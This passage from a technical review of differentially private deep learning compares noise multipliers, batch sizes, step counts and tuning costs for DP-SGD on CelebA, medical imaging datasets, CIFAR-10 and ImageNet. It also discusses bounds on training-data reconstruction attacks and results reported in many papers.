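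| 32 | 0.62 / 0.13 / 97% | 0.63 / 0.13 / 74% | 0.63 / 0.13 / 96.7% | 0.86 / 0 / 70% |
| 64 | 0.50 / 0 / 98% | 0.50 / 0 / 77% | 0.50 / 0 / 96.3% | 0.64 / 0 / 72% |
| No privacy | – / – / 99% | – / – / 91% | – / – / 97.1% | – / – / 78% |

On CelebA at ε = 16, the model is one point less accurate than without privacy, and no attacker can get the average error below half that of the population guess. The limit rises to 0.59 of the population guess's error when Bourne and Allison measure error with LPIPS, a score based on neural-network features that tracks how similar two images look to people. CelebA is a favourable case because its task is easy. On CIFAR-10, the same ε lowers accuracy by 20 points, though tuning might recover some of this loss because the learning rate was the same at every ε.

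Between ε = 16 and ε = 32, the floor collapses on all four datasets, as the leakage counted against CIFAR-10 images rises from 5 bits to 13. Thirteen bits is a tiny fraction of a 24,576-bit image, and the collapse is due more to how the proof counts leaked bits than to the images. The proof doesn't identify which block the leaked bits describe, so it counts the full γ against every block. Bourne and Allison estimate that this lowers the floor by 0.10 to 0.33.

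They also compared the floor with an adapted version of Hayes and colleagues' attack. They ran it against a model built to be as easy to attack as possible, in which each record's gradient is the image itself. The attacker had tens of thousands of similar images, but not the target, and produced a weighted average of them. The table gives average ratios over 100 targets for one step without sampling.

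| σ | Bits | CelebA floor | CelebA attack | MNIST floor | MNIST attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.62 |

The attack always did worse than the floor allows, and spreading the same number of bits over 100 randomly sampled steps usually weakened it further. Its last CelebA result is poor evidence that σ = 0.1 protects training images, because a weighted average of other people's faces cannot closely match a new face at any noise level.

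The floor applies to the population average, so individual targets can fall below it. At 0.72 bits or less, between 9% and 40% of them did. This can happen because some faces are already close to the average face, but it means a developer can't promise any particular person a ratio of 0.7.

### Setting σ from a reconstruction target

Because γ depends only on the training schedule, a developer can choose σ from a reconstruction target before training starts. They estimate the entropy from a sample of images, find the largest γ, in bits, that keeps the floor at the target, and solve for the σ that gives this γ over the planned steps.

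For a target ratio of 0.7 on CelebA, the budget is just under 1.8 bits, since the floor at 1.8 bits is 0.696. The 4,400-step schedule above then needs σ slightly above 1.15. Halving the number of steps at the same batch size doubles the budget per step, which lowers the required σ to about 0.9. A target of 0.8 with the full schedule would need σ of about 1.8.

Trial runs also use up the budget if the attacker can see them. Five runs on the protected images, including the final one, would have to share the 1.8 bits, which would raise σ to about 2.2 in each. Bourne and Allison leave trial runs out of their figures, as most studies do. A developer can avoid using the budget on trial runs by tuning on other images.

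### Medical images at very large ε

In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained models with a far larger ε, of a billion or more. They used three datasets. RadImageNet has over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which they sorted by whether the patient needs immediate treatment. MSD Liver has 131 CT scans on which the model has to outline the liver and any tumours.

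The first two rows below give Matthews correlation, which is 0% for random predictions and 100% for perfect ones. The other rows give the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the true one.

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| HAM10000 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
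| Liver | 42.8% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Liver tumours | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

RadImageNet used 32 and 10¹², while the other two used 20 and 10⁹. At the largest ε, the private models for the two small datasets did about as well as non-private ones, with no statistically significant difference.

Ziller and colleagues then attacked the training process as a malicious server in federated learning would. The server chooses the network and sets the batch size to one, which lets it calculate the input image from the gradient. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it scored above 80% on structural similarity to the original, a standard measure for comparing images. Without differential privacy, the attack recovered every image. With noise, it recovered none at any ε in the table. Even at the largest ε, where σ in the attack was only 0.054 for RadImageNet, 0.02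 for HAM10000 and 0.0054 for MSD Liver, no reconstruction succeeded. Training for the accuracy figures generally used more noise. But at ε = 10¹⁵, the attack reconstructed 39% of the liver images with an error of at most 10%.

Ziller and colleagues conclude from this that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), the journal version, keeps that conclusion. Early stopping would not help here, because this attacker reads the gradients during training. Liu and colleagues preferred it to low noise as a defence for finished models.

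One objection is that such settings do nothing to hide membership, and Balle and colleagues' standard example of sensitive membership is health data. Ziller and colleagues reply that a membership attacker must already have the patient's image, so the attack reveals little more, and that patients probably worry more about someone recovering their scans. They accept that developers who need to protect membership should use a smaller ε.

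This reply is fairly convincing for a general collection of scans, but it is weaker when being in the dataset reveals something the image does not, such as that the patient was treated at a particular clinic.

The other objection is that the protection was shown only against the attacks Ziller and colleagues tested. The theoretical limit on reconstruction was 100% for all three datasets at the largest ε, and 74% for MSD Liver at ε = 20. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the limit, and they warn against treating their results as permission to use any ε. They claim that a very large ε is better than no privacy, and their experiments support this.

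Their success criterion also doesn't cover attackers who want only part of an image. One unsampled step at σ = 0.02 can reveal up to about 1,800 bits by Bourne and Allison's measure. In the worst case, according to the shortlist formula, an attacker could reliably pick the right record from 10⁵⁰⁰ candidates. An attacker who knows most of a scan and wants one detail may succeed where the whole-image attack failed.

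How much a developer gains by taking these risks depends on the dataset's size. On RadImageNet, raising ε from 32 to 10¹² adds less than one point of correlation, so there is little reason to give up the stronger guarantee. With 131 liver scans, the tumour outlines are useless at ε = 20, and the realistic alternatives are a very large ε, more data or no privacy.

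## CIFAR-10 from scratch: the best multiplier for a fixed guarantee

Fixing ε does not determine σ, because a noisier run can take more steps under the same guarantee. A developer must still choose between a short run with little noise and a long run with a lot. De and colleagues searched for the best compromise on CIFAR-10, training from random parameters without public images. With batches of 4,096 and ε = 8, accuracy peaked at a σ of about 3.

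### Trading noise for steps

Their network was WRN-16-4, a 16-layer version of a standard image network with widened layers. They trained it on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images at δ = 10⁻⁵ and measured accuracy on the other 5,000. For each training length, they computed the σ that would use up the privacy budget exactly and retuned the step size.

The table shows what the budget allows under Rényi accounting, the method they used.

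| σ | Steps allowed | Passes over the data | Noise averaged over the run (σ = 3 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 470 | 43 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 990 | 90 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2,470 | 225 | 1 |
| 4 | 4,550 | 410 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 10,500 | 950 | 0.97 |

The last column compares values of σ/√T, the noise left after averaging all T updates. This is the relevant quantity if the developer uses a smaller step size for longer runs, so that the parameters can move the same total distance.

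Below σ = 3, a run gets fewer updates and has more averaged noise. At σ = 1.5, the privacy budget runs out after 470 updates, which is very few for a deep network trained from scratch, and the averaged noise is 14% higher than at σ = 3. The averaged noise is higher because the privacy loss per update rises steeply at low σ. Halving σ from 3 to 1.5 cuts the number of updates by a factor of five, rather than the factor of four predicted by the square-root rule.

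Above σ = 3 the square-root rule holds almost exactly, so averaging over more steps does little more than offset the extra noise those steps require. Even an unlimited number of steps would reduce the averaged noise by less than 4%. Going from σ = 3 to σ = 6 therefore takes four times the computation and barely reduces the averaged noise.

De and colleagues found that accuracy falls above σ = 3, although by this arithmetic it should level off. Accuracy on the training images peaks at the same σ, so overfitting can't be the reason. They tried step sizes on a logarithmic grid. Longer runs need smaller steps, so if the grid was coarse, it could account for part of the fall. They also saw a peak with a 40-layer network and batches of 16,384, and they report one at other batch sizes.

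### Accuracy at each guarantee

For their final results, De and colleagues tuned σ and the step size separately for each ε, retrained on all 50,000 images and measured accuracy on the official test set. They trained WRN-16-4 with batches of 4,096 and the 40-layer WRN-40-4 with batches of 16,384.

| ε | WRN-16-4: σ | Steps | Accuracy | WRN-40-4: σ | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
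| 1 | 10 | 875 | 56.8% | 40 | 906 | 56.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 1,125 | 64.9% | 24 | 1,156 | 65.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 1,593 | 69.2% | 20 | 1,656 | 70.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,687 | 71.9% | 16 | 1,765 | 73.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 1,843 | 77.0% | 12 | 2,007 | 78.8% |
| 8 | 3 | 2,468 | 79.5% | 9.4 | 2,000 | 81.4% |

Their headline accuracies for ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 56.8%, 65.9%, 73.5% and 81.4%. Each comes from the better network at that ε, which is WRN-16-4 (σ = 10) for ε = 1 and WRN-40-4 (σ = 24, 16 and 9.4) for the rest. The four figures together therefore don't show how noise affects a single network.

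On WRN-40-4, tightening ε from 8 to 1 raises σ by a factor of 4.3 and lowers accuracy by 25 points, or about 12 points for each doubling of σ. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points per unit of σ between σ = 9.4 and 16, but by only 0.6 between 24 and 40. Because the number of steps, T, also changes, σ/√T is a fairer measure of the noise. Each doubling of σ/√T lowers accuracy by about 9 points on both networks. At that rate, a developer who could cut σ by a tenth without shortening the run or weakening the guarantee might gain a little over one point.

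The best run for a tighter guarantee has fewer steps as well as more noise. De and colleagues describe the best number of steps as roughly proportional to ε, but in their table it falls by less than a factor of three when ε falls by a factor of eight.

The last WRN-16-4 row needs a correction. On the 45,000 images used for tuning, 2,468 steps at σ = 3 reach ε = 8. On all 50,000 images, the sampling rate is lower, and the same schedule gives only about ε = 7 under Rényi accounting. The final run therefore was either more private than labeled or took more steps than the paper lists.

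The choice of σ also explains only a small part of the 81.4% accuracy. De and colleagues started with a plain WRN-40-4 and batches of 256, which reached 50.8% on the held-out images at ε = 8. Adding normalisation layers that treat each image separately raised this to 66.3%. Increasing the batch size to 4,096 then raised it to 70.0%, and standardising the weights raised it to 71.2%.

Next, they computed gradients on 16 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image and averaged them before clipping, which raised accuracy by 7 points. Each image still contributes at most C to the sum, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Averaging the parameters over recent steps brought the final accuracy to 79.7%. They retuned σ and the step size along the way, but tuning σ alone could not have raised accuracy by 29 points.

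At ε = 1 and 2, Tramèr and Boneh's older approach did better, with 60.3% and 67.2% accuracy. It passes each image through fixed, hand-designed filters called a scattering network and trains only a small classifier on the result. This classifier learns a lot in few steps, which suits a small privacy budget. A larger budget helps it less, because the linear version reaches only 71% even without privacy.

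### How flat the peak is

At a loss of 9 accuracy points per doubling of the averaged noise, σ = 2 should lose less than one point to noise compared with σ = 3, and σ = 1.5 should lose less than two. For comparison, accuracy across repeated WRN-16-4 runs at ε = 8 has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Any larger loss at low σ would have to come from too few steps. On these estimates, a developer can choose a σ a third away from the best without losing much accuracy, and σ = 2 takes 60% less computation than σ = 3.

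Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*. They looked for a better noise distribution than the Gaussian and did not find one, but as part of that work they trained image classifiers at σ = 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. For each σ, they tuned the other settings and recorded the best accuracy reached before the run exceeded its ε limit. They conclude that σ has a "relatively weak effect on accuracy".

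Their CIFAR-10 experiment covered a narrow range of σ and stopped every run after at most 100 passes over the data. It also used a small network on scattering features, which work well even with poorly chosen settings. In Tramèr and Boneh's search at ε = 3, the worst settings for a linear classifier on these features beat the best settings for a network trained on raw pixels. The experiment therefore supports a flat peak between σ = 2 and 3 for the small network, but it is weak evidence for how a Wide-ResNet would perform at σ = 1 or 6.

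Rinberg and colleagues did not find the gain that De and colleagues got from training with larger batches for more epochs, and they suggest that their new noise distribution removes it. This can't be right, because their family of distributions includes the ordinary Gaussian, which makes the method plain DP-SGD. A simpler explanation is that the search settings they list do not include batch size.

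The best σ depends on the optimiser too. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) compares five private optimisers on CIFAR-10 at several noise multipliers, all with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Its own method, which adapts the step size for each parameter, matched or beat DP-SGD at the higher noise levels. However, DP-SGD appears to have used a step size of 4.0 throughout, which would put it at a disadvantage in the longer, noisier runs.

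### Why studies disagree about batch size

De and colleagues increased the batch size for WRN-16-4 from 256 to 16,384, retuning σ, T and the step size each time. Accuracy at ε = 8 kept rising, for a total gain of about 8 points. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier concluded that batch size barely matters. Their training curves for batches of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 nearly coincide at ε = 3.

Tramèr and Boneh's argument compares k small steps with one large step. Suppose the number of passes is fixed and the σ required for a given ε grows as the square root of B. The k small steps, with step size η, add noise with variance

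$$k\left(\frac{\eta\sigma}{B}\right)^2.$$

One step with k times the batch, k times the step size and √k times the noise multiplier adds

$$\left(\frac{k\eta\cdot\sqrt{k}\,\sigma}{kB}\right)^2=k\left(\frac{\eta\sigma}{B}\right)^2.$$

The noise is identical, and if the gradients change little over the k small steps, so is the progress.

The square-root rule holds well in their experiment. Over 60 passes at ε = 3, the σ calculated from the formula for μ rises from about 1.3 at B = 512 to 3.2 at B = 4,096, a factor of 2.5, which is close to the 2.8 the rule predicts. De and colleagues used a weaker guarantee and went down to batches of 256, where σ stays below 1 for any run of up to 200 passes. The rule fails at such low values of σ, and small batches have much more noise than it predicts.

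Another difference between the studies is that Tramèr and Boneh kept the number of passes at 60 for every batch size, while De and colleagues let it vary. De and colleagues found that the best number of passes is roughly constant for small batches, so the best number of steps falls as batches grow. Beyond a certain batch size, the best number of steps levels off and the best number of passes grows in proportion to batch size. The best step size grows with batch size at first and then levels off too, so Tramèr and Boneh's proportional scaling works only up to a certain batch size.

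Very large batches therefore help only if the developer uses more computation. Tramèr and Boneh also found that, with at most 120 passes, overly large batches hurt the networks trained on raw pixels. De and colleagues suggest B ≈ 2,048 on this task for anyone short of computing power.

In the accuracy table above, WRN-40-4 has four times the batch size of WRN-16-4 and, at every ε up to 6, exactly four times the σ. The noise in the average gradient is therefore the same for both, and the numbers of steps are close. The larger batch must help in some other way, if it helps at all. (The networks also differ in depth, and WRN-40-4 used 32 altered copies of each image instead of 16, so the table can't isolate the effect of batch size.)

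In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) split the variance of the gradient into a part from the added noise and a part from the random choice of examples. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the effective variance from the added noise does not depend on batch size, so larger batches reduce only the variance from sampling. With finitely many steps, larger batches reduce the total variance even more.

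A common recipe for choosing the batch size is to plot σ/B against batch size and pick the smallest batch at which the curve flattens. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that this recipe, designed for a fixed number of steps, gives no useful guidance when the number of passes is fixed. With fixed passes, larger batches mean fewer steps, and the plot doesn't show how much that hurts the model.

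Ponomareva and colleagues note that training for more epochs with more noise usually helps at the same ε. That fits the left side of De and colleagues' peak, where a developer with limited computing power will usually be.

### Changing the noise during training

So far σ has stayed constant throughout each run. With heavy noise, the privacy loss from a step is proportional to 1/σ², so a developer can add less noise in some steps and more in others while keeping the same guarantee. For a fixed total of 1/σ², the total noise variance is smallest when σ is constant, so varying σ can help only if some steps matter more than others.

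Huang and Xie (2025), in *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, argue that early steps matter more when the classes are unbalanced, because a model can learn early to predict the common class. They tested this on HAM10000, a skin-lesion photograph dataset, starting from a pretrained network. Training had three stages, and σ rose by a quarter between stages while the clipping norm fell. Accuracy at ε = 3 was 80.7%, against 78.5% with constant settings. At ε = 8 and 16 the gains were about 1.4 points.

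By the heavy-noise rule, the schedule adds about 7% to the noise accumulated over the run, so something else, quite possibly the clipping norm, must more than offset it. An older method that starts with the most noise and then reduces it also adjusts the clipping norm, and it beat constant settings by 1.2 points at ε = 3. The newer schedule is also sensitive to its design, since using four stages instead of three lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Its guarantee is weak, because δ = 10⁻³ on about 10,000 images would permit a procedure that exposes ten of them outright.

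Another approach limits the total noise by making each step's noise partly cancel the noise from earlier steps. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) does this on CIFAR-10, using public images to estimate which directions in parameter space are most sensitive. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.8% at ε = 5 and from 64.0% to 69.9% at ε = 8. These gains are larger than Huang and Xie's, but the baselines were far below De and colleagues' 81.4%. A better-tuned model might gain less.

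### Results since 2022

A few months after De and colleagues' paper first appeared, Klause and colleagues combined its techniques with an extra normalisation layer and reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8. Most later progress has come from changing what the network starts with. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) finds that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 without pretraining on real images comes from adding synthetic data, following a 2023 method by Xinyu Tang and colleagues. That method first trains the network on images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data. At ε = 1, it reached 72.3%, 15 points above De and colleagues' result.

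*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83.0% at ε = 1, the highest recent figure, but this is not comparable with DP-SGD results because its method protects less, as the paper acknowledges. For training from scratch, *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports accuracies of 64.4%, 71.1% and 72.8% at three privacy levels with a method that updates only some of the parameters, compared with 55.2%, 60.8% and 68.5% for its DP-SGD baseline.

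Comparison tables in these papers sensibly give ε and leave out σ, which is a poor guide to accuracy without the batch size and the number of steps. For example, Rinberg and colleagues' scattering-feature models reached 63.5% at ε = 1 with ordinary Gaussian noise and σ between 2 and 3. De and colleagues' WRN-16-4 reached 56.8% at σ = 10. Some of the scattering-feature models' advantage over Tramèr and Boneh's 60.3% comes from numerical accounting.

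Rankings on CIFAR-10 may not hold for other images either. In one of the medical tests in *Rethinking Benchmarks*, at ε = 8, a small network on scattering features scored 67.4% and a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch scored 57.7%, on a measure where 50% is chance.

### The privacy cost of tuning

Searching for the best σ means training on the private images many times. One unusual image can change which σ performs best, so the chosen σ can reveal something about that image, and so can the final model trained with it. De and colleagues don't count this leakage in their ε. Neither do Tramèr and Boneh, who argue that a full accounting is hardly possible because earlier work on the same data has already influenced the choice of network and the ranges to search.

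Ten runs at ε = 8 would add up to about ε = 35 under Rényi accounting if every trial were treated as part of one long run. But a developer who publishes only the best model reveals much less than one who publishes all ten. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows how to take advantage of this. The developer draws the number of runs K at random, picks the settings for each run at random from a list fixed in advance, and releases only the best result. Keeping K random and secret limits what an attacker can learn from how good the best result is.

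If each run has Rényi cost R(α) at order α, and K follows a logarithmic distribution with parameter γ, the whole search has cost

$$R'(\alpha)=R(\alpha)+\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)R(\beta)+\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\beta}+\frac{\ln \mathbb E[K]}{\alpha-1}$$

for any second order β > 1, which the developer chooses to make the total as small as possible. A smaller γ means more runs on average.

For an average of ten runs, each with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives a total ε of nearly 12. For runs with ε = 1, the total is about 1.8. Keeping the total at 8 would require ε of about 5.2 for each run. Judging by De and colleagues' table, that would reduce accuracy from 81.4% to around 77%. With an average of a hundred runs, each would need ε = 4.3, and accuracy would fall to about 74%. Accounting for a modest search can therefore reduce accuracy more than a poor choice of σ would. When the average is ten,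 the procedure also has a 27% chance of stopping after a single randomly chosen setting.

In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Antti Koskela and Tejas Kulkarni (2023) tune on a random subset of the private data and then carry the best settings over to the full dataset. The search leaves out most of the images, which reduces the privacy loss from tuning and makes each trial quicker. In their experiments, this method gave a consistently better balance of privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's.

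The best settings change with the size of the dataset. When Tramèr and Boneh enlarged their training set at ε = 3, the best runs had more steps and larger step sizes. A developer who tunes on a tenth of the images has to correct for this. They also have to recompute σ for the full dataset, because the same batch size gives a much lower sampling rate there.

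## ImageNet: raising the noise and the batch size together

A full private training run on ImageNet takes days on dozens of processors, so few developers can search for the best σ as De and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The dataset has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Within about two years, researchers training from scratch raised accuracy from 7% to 39% while also tightening the privacy guarantee. They used a higher noise multiplier and offset the extra noise with much larger batches.

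### From 7% to 39%

In *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, Kurakin, Chien and colleagues (2021) found that switching an ordinary ImageNet setup to DP-SGD gives accuracy near zero at any reasonable ε. After some tuning, their 18-layer network reached 6.9% at ε = 13.2. In later papers, De and colleagues use this result as their baseline, while Sander and colleagues use 6.2%, which comes from a different run with ε = 72 and more than a million images per batch.

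Kurakin and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch with more passes over the data and batches of 4,096, and it beat both figures, reaching 20.6% at ε = 10. Later progress was therefore smaller than it appears in the comparison tables.

| Run | Network | ε | σ | Batch size | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 10 passes | ResNet-18 | 13.2 | 0.42 | 1,024 | 12,500 | 6.9% |
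| Kurakin and colleagues, 70 passes | ResNet-18 | 10 | about 0.6 | 4,096 | 21,900 | 20.6% |
| De and colleagues, 923 passes | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 2.5 | 16,384 | 71,589 | 32.4% |
| Sander and colleagues, 460 passes | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 2.5 | 32,768 | 18,000 | 39.2% |

The σ in the second row is calculated from ε. NF-ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that trains well without batch normalisation. That common technique mixes information between images, so it doesn't work with DP-SGD. An ordinary 50-layer network reaches about 75% accuracy without privacy.

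The first run has the lowest noise multiplier and the weakest guarantee in the table. After averaging over all updates, it still has more than six times as much noise as De and colleagues' run, because it uses small batches and makes far fewer updates.

That noise may also explain why Kurakin and colleagues recommended small networks. Their 50-layer network reached only 5.0% accuracy at ε = 13.2, although it beat their 18-layer network when both were trained without privacy. The later results show that a 50-layer network can do well under a tighter guarantee when the batches are large enough.

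Sander and colleagues report a gain of 9 points over the previous best, measured against their own rerun of De and colleagues' method, which reached 30.2%. The gain over De and colleagues' published result of 32.4% is 6.8 points. The two runs needed about the same number of gradient calculations, because Sander and colleagues made half as many passes over the data but used eight altered copies of each image instead of four.

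The record has hardly changed since. In November 2025, *DP-MicroAdam* reported 38.1% at ε = 8 and still listed 39.2% as the best result. The network had 16 layers, and the optimiser updates only the largest coordinates of the noisy gradient. Training took 68 GPU-days (8.5 days on eight GPUs), compared with the 128 GPU-days that Sander and colleagues needed to reproduce De and colleagues' run.

### The total amount of noise

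Sander and colleagues' main idea is to separate two effects of σ. The noise in each optimiser update depends on σ/B, while the privacy guarantee depends on σ, q and T. If a developer can change σ, q and T without changing σ/B, it should be possible to study training on small batches, which need less compute, and address privacy later.

Consider what one record adds to the run and how much noise covers it. The record takes part in qT steps on average and adds at most C/B to the average gradient each time, so it contributes at most qTC/B in total. The noise in each step has standard deviation σC/B. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it adds up to √T·σC/B. Dividing the contribution by the noise gives q√T/σ, and Sander and colleagues define η from half the square of this ratio:

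$$\eta^2=\frac{q^2T}{2\sigma^2}.$$

They call 1/η the total amount of noise, or TAN.

To get from η to ε, they looked at the Rényi cost of one step. When σ is above about 2, they found that this cost is very close to αq²/(2σ²) at the orders α that matter. Over T steps it comes to αη², so the Rényi formula for ε becomes

$$\varepsilon\approx\min_{\alpha>1}\Big(\alpha\eta^2+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\Big).$$

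The minimum is at α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ))/η, which gives

$$\varepsilon\approx\eta^2+2\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

At high noise, η is μ/√2, so this formula is the same as the earlier approximation for ε in terms of μ. For De and colleagues' ImageNet run, η is about 0.98 and the formula gives ε = 8.26, while the accountant gives 8.0.

Doubling the batch size and cutting the number of steps to a quarter leaves q²T unchanged, so by the formula ε should stay the same. Sander and colleagues did this at σ = 2.5, going from 72,000 steps with batches of 16,384 to 18,000 steps with batches of 32,768. The accountant's ε rose from 7.97 to 8.00.

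The formula fails below σ = 2 because the privacy loss per step grows much faster than 1/σ² as the noise falls. Sander and colleagues plotted ε against σ with η held constant. They found that ε is flat above σ = 2 but climbs steeply as σ falls below 2, which they call a "privacy wall". They found no meaningful guarantee below about σ = 0.5.

### Doubling both numbers

Suppose a developer doubles B and σ together and keeps the number of steps fixed. The noise in the average gradient, σ/B, stays the same, and so does η, because q doubles along with σ. This means ε barely changes if σ is already high, but falls a lot if σ is low, because the run moves off the steep part of the curve.

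The table shows this for 72,000 steps on ImageNet at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, with σ/B fixed at the value De and colleagues used. The ε values come from Rényi accounting with the sharper conversion.

| Batch size | σ | ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.31 | over 100 | 1/8 |
| 4,096 | 0.625 | about 20 | 1/4 |
| 8,192 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 1/2 |
| 16,384 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 32,768 | 5 | 7.7 | 2 |
| 65,536 | 10 | 7.6 | 4 |

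The total amount of noise is the same in every row, and the formula gives ε ≈ 8.2 for all of them. Raising σ from 0.625 to 1.25 doubles the computation and more than halves ε, but raising it from 5 to 10, which also doubles the computation, lowers ε by only about 0.1.

Sander and colleagues use this to explain why the best published runs tend to have σ between 2 and 4, as with the peak near 3 on CIFAR-10. A developer who searches over batch sizes at a fixed ε keeps finding improvements until σ passes 2. Above 4, halving both σ and the batch size halves the computation with almost no loss of privacy.

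Large batches take a lot of computation, and DP-SGD adds more because it needs a separate gradient for every image. De and colleagues measured a ninefold slowdown per update for NF-ResNet-50 on Google's TPU chips. Kurakin and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.5 to 2 times on GPUs, with software that combined the per-image calculations automatically. Memory is less of an obstacle, since a program can process a large batch in pieces and add up the clipped gradients before updating the model.

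### When a larger batch cannot help

Kurakin and colleagues had already tried scaling σ and B together, raising the batch size from 1,024 to 65,536 while keeping the number of steps at about 12,500. Accuracy stayed between 56.0% and 57.9%, while ε fell from 980 million to 67,000. They called the resulting ε values "entirely unacceptable for privacy", but ε was still falling quickly, which might suggest using an even larger batch.

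It would not have been enough. Since q = B/N, the definition of η can be rewritten as

$$\eta=\frac{\sqrt{T/2}}{N\,(\sigma/B)}.$$

The batch size now appears only in the ratio σ/B. For Kurakin and colleagues' ratio and number of steps, η is about 22, and the formula gives ε ≈ 670. Even using all 1.28 million images in every step would leave ε near that level. To lower ε further, they would have needed fewer steps or more noise in each average gradient, and either could have reduced accuracy.

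Their full set of runs shows how much accuracy can be lost this way. At the same σ/B but with only 780 steps, a run with batches of just over a million images had ε = 72 and reached 6.2% accuracy. The formula gives 73 for this run, so a larger batch would have gained almost nothing.

A developer can do this calculation before buying any computing time. If the formula gives an ε that is too high for the chosen σ/B, number of steps and dataset size, raising σ and B together will not fix it.

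### Tuning on batches of 128

Keeping σ/B constant also greatly reduces the compute needed for tuning. To imitate a run with σ = 2.5 and batches of 16,384, Sander and colleagues used a σ of about 0.02 and batches of 128, so each of the 72,000 steps processed 1/128 as many images. A full run took four days on 32 GPUs, while an imitation took less than a day on one.

Sander and colleagues used these small runs to choose the step size, how to average the parameters and how to alter the training images. Doubling De and colleagues' step size from 4 to 8 raised accuracy by 1.0 point. Averaging the parameters over a shorter period added another 1.2 points, and using eight mildly altered copies of each image added 3.0. The same settings were also best at batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024. Using them in one full-size run raised accuracy from 30.2% to 36.1%, a slightly larger gain than expected from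 the small runs.

Next they varied the number of steps, changing the batch size to keep η constant. In small runs, 18,000 steps did 1.3 points better than 72,000, while 288,000 did 1.9 points worse and 9,000 did 6.2 points worse. The full-size run with 18,000 steps reached 39.2%, a gain of 3.1 points, which was larger than the gain in the small runs. They tested only four step counts, so a better one may lie between them.

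With σ/B and the number of steps fixed, CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly changed with batch size, but ImageNet accuracy fell slightly each time the batch size doubled. The noise added to the average gradient is the same at every batch size, so Sander and colleagues suspect that the randomness from choosing fewer images helps training, as it often does without privacy. Kurakin and colleagues saw no steady decline, but they used a single step size throughout.

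Ponomareva and colleagues' survey similarly recommends that a developer first use small batches to find a σ/B at which the model still learns well, then scale σ and B up together until the guarantee is strong enough. This suits someone who doesn't yet know how much noise the model can take. Sander and colleagues instead start with a full-size run that already meets the target ε and scale it down to find better settings. This avoids the problem Kurakin and colleagues ran into, because the ratio being tested is known to be compatible with the target.

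Both methods have a privacy problem if the trial runs use the sensitive images. A trial with σ = 0.02 has no meaningful privacy guarantee, and Sander and colleagues, like most researchers, don't include tuning in their stated ε. They suggest tuning on a similar public dataset where one exists, and acknowledge that their method is unusable where rules forbid any non-private training on the data.

### Twice as much data

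Collecting more images improves privacy without any change to the training settings. If the dataset doubles while B, σ and T stay fixed, the sampling rate and η both halve. The amount of noise added during training stays the same, but the training images are more varied.

Sander and colleagues compared training on half of CIFAR-10 with training on all of it, using σ = 3, B = 4,096 and 2,500 steps. Using the full dataset lowered ε from 13.7 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0%. On ImageNet, going from 600,000 images to 1.2 million lowered the formula's ε from 18.1 to 8.3 and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. They set δ to 1/N in these comparisons, so δ also halved.

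Very small datasets show the reverse. With only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the same settings gave ε = 150 and 59.9% accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

Pretraining on other images raises accuracy far more than any choice of σ. De and colleagues trained a large network, NFNet-F3, without privacy on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled images. They then used DP-SGD to train only a new last layer on ImageNet, with batches of 262,144.

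| ε | σ | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.6 | 100 | 77.6% |
| 0.5 | 57.2 | 1,000 | 83.8% |
| 1 | 29.9 | 1,000 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 15.8 | 1,000 | 85.6% |
| 4 | 8.4 | 1,000 | 86.0% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 1,000 | 86.7% |
| No privacy | – | – | 88.5% |

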